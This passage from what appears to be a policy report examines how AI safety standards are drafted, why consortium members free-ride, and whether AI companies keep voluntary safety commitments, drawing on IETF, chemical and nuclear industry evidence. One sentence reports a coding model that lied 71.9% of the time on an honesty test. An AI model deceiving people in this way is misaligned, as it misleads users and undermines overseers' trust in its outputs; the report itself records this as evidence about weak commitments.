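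4. National members vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then changes in substance, a final vote of eight weeks follows.
5. ISO publishes the standard a few weeks later.

The whole process usually takes about three years. The votes and the comment period take less than a year in total, so experts spend most of the time writing and dealing with objections.

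A company has good reason to object if a draft would force it to redesign a product. It can raise the same objection in the working group, in the comments, and through the national body that votes. A company with offices in several countries can do this through several national bodies at once. The committee has to answer each objection, even the ones it rejects.

### How much commercial interests slow things down

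Simcoe (2010) measured this delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in *Standard Setting Committees*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012. The IETF maintains many of the technical standards the internet runs on. The chair of each working group decides, without a formal ballot, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which requires the agreement of well over half of the active participants.

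Simcoe studied 2,601 proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003 and considered by 249 working groups. He measured commercial interest by the share of company addresses on a group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Groups with many company members might be slow because they work on harder problems. To check this, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the same groups published only for information or as experiments. Both kinds go through the same review, but only the standards carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over the other documents. If groups with many company members are slower to produce standards but not the other documents, harder problems are probably not the cause.

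Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Company participation grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months, a large increase when the average standard took 774 days. His other ways of making the comparison gave estimates from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The delays were longest for standards close to the applications that companies were selling, and small or absent for the older routing technology underneath.

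The study is strong evidence that financial interests slow consensus, but it is a limited guide to AI safety. Internet companies mostly fought over whose technology would become the standard, and delay hurt all of them. A company that dislikes a safety standard, however, may be happy if the committee never finishes.

Simcoe also measured who took part, not how many. In his mathematical model, adding members has no clear effect on delay. A consortium with hundreds of members could therefore work quickly if few of them have money at stake or if none of them can block a text.

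### Four attempts in AI

Four recent AI texts show the results of different ways of drafting. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The European standards are meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The EU code of practice covers general-purpose models. AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons that grades how safely a chatbot answers.

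| | ISO/IEC 42001 | European AI Act standards | EU code of practice | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Experts whom national standards bodies appointed | A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC | Independent chairs, with comments from about 1,000 participants | A working group from companies, universities and non-profits |
| Dates | Published December 2023 | Requested 2023; first standard published July 2026 | September 2024 to July 2025 | Late 2023 to December 2024 |
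| Main dispute | Whether it suits the AI Act's idea of risk | Level of detail; influence of large companies | Copyright, outside evaluation, which risks to cover | Which harms to test and how to judge answers |
| Uptake | Certificates for Anthropic and for parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Too early; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | 26 signatories by August 2025; Meta refused | Public grades for many leading developers' models |

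### Could a company fail?

AILuminate is the most specific of the four. Its first full version tested each model with about 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. AI systems judged the answers, and MLCommons gave each model one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with reference models. No model earned the top grade at launch, and one, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, got the lowest.

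The benchmark's precision comes partly from its narrow scope. It tested single answers to single prompts, so a good grade was weak evidence of how well a model would behave as an agent working for hours with access to other computers.

ISO/IEC 42001 is much easier to satisfy. An auditor can refuse a certificate if a company has no procedure for assessing risks or ignores the one it has. But the company largely sets its own criteria for accepting risks, so it could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that helps people break into computer networks.

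The European Commission decided that this standard could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what "risk" means and what management systems are for. Risk in ISO's management standards usually means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

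The committee working for the EU had trouble being specific too. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Davenport, who heads one of the working groups, marks the planned section on measures of bias "help welcomed" in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. This is the section an auditor would most need to conclude that a system is too biased.

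The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything", but it has the same basic limit as ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance can show that a provider keeps proper records and controls its development process, but other standards will have to cover subjects such as cybersecurity and logging.

The EU code is specific in some places and vague in others. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents are easy to check. Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for the most serious risks, is harder to check because it requires "appropriate" resources and a healthy risk culture. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report includes a detailed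 checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying, the division of responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### Did the text arrive in time?

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee in June 2021, and the Commission asked them for standards in 2023. They were supposed to finish by August 2025, but by that April they had told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026.

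Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, blames the delay on the number and complexity of the texts, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requests for standards on subjects where no good practice existed yet. Such delays are common in Europe. He notes that the revision of a cement standard had gone on for more than ten years, and that AI is probably a little harder to standardize.

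In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the national members would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. Skipping the vote saves only a couple of months, so the smaller drafting group was probably the more important change.

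EN 18286 went to a final vote anyway, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to its record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Authorities now presume that companies following the standard meet Article 17, which is called a "presumption of conformity". In early December it was still the only AI Act standard that gave companies this presumption, though the two bodies had hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of the year.

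Lawmakers postponed most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as toys, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. That would have given a company that wanted to delay the law a strong reason to delay a draft standard, an incentive that fixed dates largely remove.

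The code of practice was also late, but only by about ten weeks. It came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Writing it took less than ten months, even though it had several times as many participants as the European standards committee appears to have.

The main reason is probably that the participants could not block it. They sent comments and attended meetings while independent chairs, most of them academics, wrote three drafts and a final version. The chairs also had a legal deadline and wrote for far fewer companies. These differences make the comparison an imperfect test, but it fits Simcoe's finding that a large membership does not have to be slow.

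The chairs' control led to complaints from civil society groups that model developers got separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into possible gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

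Specific guidelines can also be harder to finish early and keep current. ISO/IEC 42001 was ready early and ages slowly because it contains little about particular models. A benchmark such as AILuminate ages much faster, since developers may train their models to handle similar prompts, and models gain abilities that the prompts do not test. It therefore needs frequent revision, which a committee on a three-year cycle could not provide.

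### Did anyone behave differently?

It is easier to measure how many companies adopt a guideline than whether it changes what they do. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but it had published its own safety policy more than a year earlier. Certification is easiest for companies that already have good procedures, so a certificate may only show that a company was careful before it applied.

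It is also hard to tell whether signing the code changed what companies do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Several of these companies already had safety frameworks of the kind the code requires. Signing may have led them to add deadlines, name responsible managers or test more often, but nobody has published a comparison of their practice before and after.

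AILuminate comes closest to a usable measure, because MLCommons could use hidden prompts to test successive models from the same developer. Better grades would not prove that the benchmark caused the improvement, since developers have many other reasons to stop their models giving harmful answers.

### NIST's attempt at a faster start

NIST's zero drafts address the slowest part of standards work, writing a draft that people can agree on. In the pilot project, announced in March 2025, NIST picks a topic with the public's help, releases an outline, turns the comments into a full draft and revises it. Experts at a standards body can then start from a detailed document. People who could never serve on a committee for three years can comment by email or at a listening session.

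NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered for the pilot. One is documentation of AI models and datasets, and the other is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It left out technical measures against the risks of synthetic content and a common set of terms for the parts of an AI system.

The draft on documentation is further along. In July 2026, NIST released a full version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz, and took comments until 16 September.

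The draft on testing is well behind. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline, even though the draft had its own task group in the consortium.

A standards body must also accept the draft and put it through its own process, during which NIST expects the draft to change. Even if starting from a zero draft halves the usual three years, a standard on testing is unlikely before 2028.

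The standard may not be very specific either. NIST plans a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, and the draft will not focus on particular test methods. This makes agreement easier because a hospital and a chatbot company can use the same text. But a company that sets itself easy requirements could follow the standard fully and still learn little about its system's dangers.

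NIST may publish more practical advice sooner in documents that don't have to go through a standards body first. In August 2026 it released a draft of one, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which covers evaluating AI across different applications.

### Is a weak text better than none?

Critics say that consensus produces a text so mild that even the most reluctant member can accept it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses large technology companies of working to keep the European standards as weak as possible. ISO/IEC 42001 and the planned testing draft are vague, which fits the criticism of consensus, but a desire to cover every kind of organisation could explain this equally well.

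Slow agreement can still produce a strong guideline. In Simcoe's model, members who hold out force the committee to wait for a better proposal, so a long dispute can improve the technology. But he adds that the benefit may disappear if members settle by adding features to the design to please everyone. In a safety guideline, the easiest compromise is often to replace a number with a word like "appropriate".

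Defenders of weak texts reply that these texts make stronger rules easier to introduce later. A shared vocabulary lets a regulator write requirements that engineers understand, and companies that already keep records can more easily accept a duty to show them to someone. There is some evidence for this. California's SB 53 turned the safety frameworks that leading developers were already publishing into a legal duty, and the EU code also made such frameworks central. But individual companies wrote the first frameworks, so this is better evidence for voluntary practice in general than for large committees.

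ISO/IEC 42001 is a less encouraging example. It was already finished and covered nearly the right subject, but the Commission still needed a different standard, EN 18286, on which the European committee spent three years. Companies that had paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification now have to check their systems against EN 18286 as well, though the earlier work probably saved them some effort.

A weak text does the most harm when it becomes the limit of what the law expects. As long as ISO/IEC 42001 was voluntary, a regulator could decide that it wasn't good enough. That is harder with a European standard once its reference is in the Official Journal, because companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference, but by then companies will have built their procedures around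 the standard.

It is therefore reasonable to accept a weak guideline if it is easy to replace and gives no legal protection to companies that follow it. If it does protect them, delay is often better than adopting a standard that no company could fail.

### Can civil society afford a seat?

Accounts differ on who writes the European standards. According to Euronews, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee and found that 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, 55% in total, while 9% came from civil society. The Commission points to a survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

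Both counts can be right, since a consultant might reasonably call herself independent. This is hard to check because the committee's internal list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the process without finding maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. Two days later her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency.

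As in the NIST consortium, the fee is a small part of what membership requires. An expert has to read long drafts and attend meetings for years, and a charity may have only one person to cover all the working groups.

The EU pays some groups to take part. Each year it grants an average of about €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for work on standards of every kind. The grants seem to help. ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions in several others. But ECOS seems only to follow the AI work, so funding for standards in general doesn't guarantee attention to AI. The Commission says that grants cover most of these groups' costs, but that long procedures and a lack of specialist skills still hold them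 back.

Civil society groups can afford a seat if someone else pays, but they still have less to bargain with. Simcoe found that standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer than company ones, after allowing for ordinary delays. He suggests that such authors are less able to make concessions because they have no patents to license and no other standards to trade votes on. Similarly, a consumer group on an AI committee can delay a bad text but has little to offer a company in return for a better one.

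### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out whether guidelines change conduct, researchers would need to compare what companies did before and after adopting them with what similar companies did without them. A list of signatories does not provide this information.

The EU code offers the best opportunity. Meta must follow the AI Act but not the code, so comparing it with signatories could separate the code's effect from the law's. But one company is a very small control group, and Meta may differ from the signatories in other ways. The Commission could provide better evidence by publishing how often signatories changed a test, a safeguard or a release date after its officials questioned their safety frameworks, giving only totals to avoid naming companies.

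Researchers could compare a model's progress on AILuminate's hidden prompts with its progress on a similar test that developers did not know about. Equal improvement on both would more likely reflect general advances in safety, while improvement only on AILuminate would probably mean that developers had trained for the test. Evidence that AILuminate itself made models safer would have to come from inside the companies, such as records showing that a developer held back a model because of a poor grade and fixed it.

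Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 could publish how many applicants failed their first audit and what they had to change. If almost all applicants pass without changing anything, companies mostly earn certification for what they already do.

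## Do members free-ride, and what stops them?

Consortium members can free-ride by using their membership to gain a reputation for safety while behaving no better than outsiders, just as a company gains one by passing an audit without changing anything. They can also use other members' findings without sharing their own, or leave others to draft the guidelines.

A member that withholds findings leaves other companies' models open to attacks it already knows about, and one that uses membership only to look responsible misleads customers and regulators. A member that skips the drafting may do less harm, because some companies want to write the guidelines. A developer such as Amazon, which joined NIST's consortium partly to influence international standards, will willingly do a charity's share of the drafting. But the guidelines may then favor the companies that wrote them.

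### Group size and clubs

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group have little reason to contribute to something they will all receive anyway, because one member's contribution hardly changes the total. They will supply too little unless someone coerces them or rewards only those who contribute. Small groups do better, partly because a single member may value the result enough to provide most of it alone.

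A large consortium can still succeed if a few members care a great deal. A larger group has more members who might be willing to pay, and a published safety test costs about the same to write whether six organisations use it or 280.

Olson was mainly concerned with benefits that everyone receives, while club theory deals with benefits that a group can keep for its members. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski apply club theory to programmes in which companies promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. Each company first decides whether joining is worth the cost, and later whether to keep its promises. Prakash and Potoski expect the later decision to depend on whether the programme monitors its members and enforces its rules.

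The main benefit of membership is usually a better reputation, which outsiders don't get. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models how free-riding and crowding affect this benefit. Crowding is a problem because a badge probably means less when many companies have it. An organiser also has to choose how strict to be, and *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash) describes a tension in all clubs between attracting members and upholding standards. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compares the rules of more than 400 programmes and concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even when the standards are strong.

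### A worked example

Suppose a member loses 3 units per period by sharing its findings, through staff time and lost advantage, and gains 5 units per period from the other members' findings. A member that shares has a net gain of 2 units per period. A member that takes the findings but shares none gains 5 units per period until the others expel it, and nothing afterwards.

Companies usually value a future benefit less than the same benefit now. Let δ (delta) be the weight a company puts on the next period. If δ is 0.9, one unit next period counts as 0.9 now, and one unit the period after counts as 0.81. Cooperating indefinitely is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

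If the other members always catch a cheat after one period, cheating is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a company gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when δ is 0.6 or higher. A company that expects to leave the group soon, or believes the next few months will decide who leads the industry, could easily have a lower δ.

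In practice the others may take a while to notice. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability p in each period, and δ is 0.9. Cooperation is worth 2/0.1, or 20 units. A cheat gets 5 now and has a probability of 1 − p of being able to cheat again next period, so cheating is worth 5/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)). Cooperation pays if p is at least one in six. Less patient companies need closer watching:

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Lowest chance of detection per period at which cooperation pays |
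|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 8% |

With the same numbers, members might share minor findings but hide serious ones. At a δ of 0.9, an expelled member loses future cooperation worth 18 units. If a member that hides a finding has a one-in-six chance of being caught, its expected loss is 3 units, which just matches what it would ordinarily lose by sharing. But a member might lose 10 units by revealing a flaw that would frighten customers, and the chance of detection would then have to be above one half to deter hiding it.

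Free-riders are much easier to detect in a small group. Among six equal members, each supplies a fifth of what any other receives, so if one stops sharing, the others each lose one unit per period and can probably work out why. Among 280, they would each lose less than 0.02 units. Few would notice, and a member that investigated would do all the work while 278 others shared the benefit. It is also hard to judge whether a hospital's memo is a fair exchange for a developer's test results.

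A central staff could check on members, as NIST could for its consortium. But a member expelled from that consortium for cheating would lose little, because anyone can use the published results for free.

In the example, the group can tell cheating from bad luck, but a company that reports no jailbreaks may simply have found none. The example also leaves out how expulsion harms the remaining members, who lose anything the cheat might have shared later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that contributors in a large group often cannot punish free-riders by refusing to cooperate without harming themselves. If members stop sharing in response to cheating, the 5 units shrink for everyone. However, engineers may share a warning to prevent harm, regardless of any threat of punishment. The example also leaves out competition for customers, which economists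 include in fuller models of security sharing.

### The chemical industry's programme

Researchers have much better data on free-riding in older industries than in AI. They have looked especially closely at Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association launched around 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

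Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required actions, such as running a programme to reduce waste, but set no targets for results. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a company could meet the waste requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

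King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less. They used a federal database of factories' toxic emissions to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

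Large and well-known companies joined more often, which fits Olson's idea that members with the most at stake will bear the burden. But companies with unusually dirty plants also joined more often. In the main comparison, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from membership and weaker evidence that membership made companies perform worse.

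The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, membership protected companies from criticism and put pressure on non-members.

#### More pollution but fewer accidents

If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, this comparison will make members look bad even when the programme helps them cut pollution. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that would not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might persuade Dow to join but would not directly reduce pollution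 at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

They estimated from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier draft found that toxic air pollution, relative to plant size, rose by 7–9% in several versions of the analysis, but found no clear effect in others. Neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

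The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for safety at work. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

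The difference probably comes from who bears the harm. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, so managers have reason to use advice on preventing one, whereas legal emissions mostly harm other people. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) suggests that workplace safety may be in every plant's own interest. It also found no significant advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

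AI developers probably face a similar split. A warning about attackers who steal models protects the company that receives it, but developers have more reason to neglect safeguards that stop a model from helping someone attack a third party, because those safeguards mainly protect other people.

#### Adding outside auditors

The association responded to its critics. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with what it called a modernised management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor every three years.

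The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not audit companies or identify breaches of regulations. When campaigners contacted members' plants two years later, only a quarter were willing and able to provide information that the programme required them to share.

Outside certification doesn't appear to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The auditors certified management practices, which don't guarantee low emissions even when they are excellent.

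Other evidence is more favorable to audits. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also requires outside auditing. Prakash and Potoski found that companies following it polluted less on average and complied better with regulations. Potoski and Prakash (2005) had reasoned that auditors deter companies from breaking rules on purpose, while the management system helps those that break them out of ignorance. It is unclear why Responsible Care's certificates did not have the same effect. One possible reason is that companies seek ISO 14001 certification individually, while the chemical association required every member to get certified, including those with no wish to change.

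### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know how a well-run plant works and where a badly run one is likely to cut corners. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with others. A bad rating can also raise what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer.

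In a detailed 1994 study of INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He also stressed the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown as well as the loss of its membership.

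INPO had other advantages that an AI consortium lacks. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so an engineer could help another company's plant without helping it take customers. Utilities also knew that one serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. AI developers may share a reputation to some extent, but a company can also gain users from a rival's scandal.

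The evidence for INPO's success is harder to test than the evidence on Responsible Care, because nearly every nuclear utility joined and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Plants might have become safer anyway as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

### Have AI companies kept their promises?

There is no public database of AI companies' conduct comparable to the one on toxic emissions. Researchers have instead checked whether the companies keep voluntary promises, which is the closest available test of whether they would follow a consortium's guidelines.

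In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies began making in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each answer, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

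The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. The scores reflect both conduct and openness, since a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit.

The scores for information sharing show that companies can get credit for membership alone. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum that could share information, because all belonged to NIST's consortium. But Wang and colleagues saw no clear sign that the consortium's members told one another about risks. Only seven companies got the point for taking part in a forum whose members did, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum.

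The Forum's six members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The question about sharing risks can account for only about 3 points of that 33-point gap. All six members had also signed in the first round, so they may have been more committed from the start. Inflection, the only first-round company outside the Forum, scored 37%, but one company is too few to tell whether membership or earlier commitment explains the gap.

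This is the opposite of Responsible Care, which attracted companies with dirtier plants. The Forum's entry conditions may keep out the worst free-riders, since a company must already publish safety guidelines and be able to delay a release. But the scores don't show that members improved after joining.

#### Promises about dangerous models

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document takes little effort, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has done it. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, had still not published a framework by mid-2026.

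Many companies that did publish a safety framework promised little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 frameworks with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without devising new practices. The researchers judged only written promises, and a company might do more than it promises.

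Several frameworks measure a model's risk against models that competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking any promise.

The Future of Life Institute graded AI companies' conduct more broadly in July 2026. A panel of seven outside experts decided the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and its standard is demanding, so the companies' ranking is probably more informative than their grades.

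Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI got around a threshold it set in August 2025. The company had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

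OpenAI also relied on its own interpretation of its rules when, in February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misalignment for such models, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute.

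Anthropic changed its rule openly. In the same month, it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

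Anthropic's reasoning is a fairly clear case of Olson's problem. Everyone would benefit if a dangerous model came out later, but a company that pauses alone bears the whole loss and may achieve little if its rivals continue. It might keep a promise to pause if it were sure the others would keep theirs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers have no forum where they must justify such decisions, and that they can revise their commitments unilaterally. A consortium could provide such a forum, although an agreement to pause would carry the antitrust risks of any coordinated slowdown.

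### Which remedies carry over to AI

#### Contribution rules

A contribution rule sets the minimum each member must give. NIST's contract requires only "reasonable efforts", and the Forum's members share voluntarily, so neither body has a contribution rule that outsiders could check.

It would make more sense to require members to run tests than to set a quota of findings, which they could fill with trivial jailbreaks. Each developer could run an agreed set of tests on every new model and send the results to the others within a fixed time, even if it found nothing. Failing to report would then look suspicious, but companies wouldn't be punished for having safe models.

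A consortium could publish how many hours of staff time each member contributed to drafting guidelines. It would need to expect fewer hours from small organisations, which might otherwise leave. Large companies might try to gain influence by supplying most of the hours, so the consortium would also need to limit how many drafters one company can provide.

#### Graded access

Graded access gives more information to members that contribute more. In the worked example, a member that shares gains 2 units per period. If the group showed non-contributors only material worth 2 units or less, a member would gain nothing by withholding its own material, even if it cared nothing about the future. The group would have to check each member's contribution before showing that member the rest.

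This remedy probably suits AI better than it suited chemicals, because much of what developers exchange is easy to withhold. A forum can reserve test data, tools and detailed analysis for contributors. But it should send urgent warnings to non-contributors too, because an unrepaired flaw would mostly harm people outside the company that failed to contribute. A developer that shared nothing could therefore receive some of the most valuable information.

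Graded access cannot prevent free-riding on published guidelines, which is most of what a body like NIST's consortium produces.

#### Audits

Audits could help most with hidden findings. An auditor could compare a developer's internal record of flaws with what the developer told the other members. In a group of six, auditing one randomly chosen member each period would give every member a one-in-six chance of an audit. In the worked example, with a δ of 0.9, that is just enough to deter cheating if the auditor always catches it. A body with 280 members would need about 47 audits per period to give each member the same chance.

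A dishonest company could keep a flaw out of its records, though this would be awkward for the engineers who had to fix it. The auditor would also need access to some of the company's most sensitive information.

Auditing whether members have earned the badge is harder. Responsible Care's experience suggests that auditors should check results, such as how often a model's safeguards fail on a hidden test, as well as procedures. Gallagher raises a similar problem with the document Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53. The document defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it.

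#### Expulsion

Expulsion alone is a weak penalty because, unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer expelled from a consortium can stay in business. The remaining members would also lose access to that developer's findings. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled one of its six members, attackers would still use that company's models, and its engineers would hear less about how to defend them, so the other five would probably hesitate for a long time before expelling it.

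King and Lenox add that antitrust rules often limit how industry associations can punish members. A consortium could reduce its antitrust risk by writing down in advance what counts as a breach and letting someone outside the industry decide whether a member has committed one. It could also begin with a milder penalty, such as suspending access to shared tools for three months, which members would be more willing to impose.

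In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. The threat of regulation can work even if some companies cheat. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's theoretical model, enough companies keep cutting pollution to preserve the programme's credibility, because stricter regulation would cost them more than the free-riders do. AI developers have less reason to behave this way if they think lawmakers will not act.

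INPO's practice of going to the regulator is the most promising substitute for expulsion, but it could make AI developers more afraid to share, especially after Amazon warned the White House about Anthropic's model. A consortium could reduce that fear by telling the regulator only that a member had repeatedly refused to contribute. The regulator could then request the findings under its own powers.

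## Do members tell one another about vulnerabilities and incidents?

Banks, power companies and other firms that run critical systems have warned one another about computer attacks since the late 1990s, so computer security has the longest record of whether competitors share such information. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton issued a directive encouraging each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The financial industry opened one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

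### How an ISAC handles a warning

Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are sending its staff fake invoices that install spying software. Its warning would typically go through five steps:

1. The bank submits a report through a secure website, either under its own name or anonymously. The report includes technical traces, such as the addresses that sent the emails.
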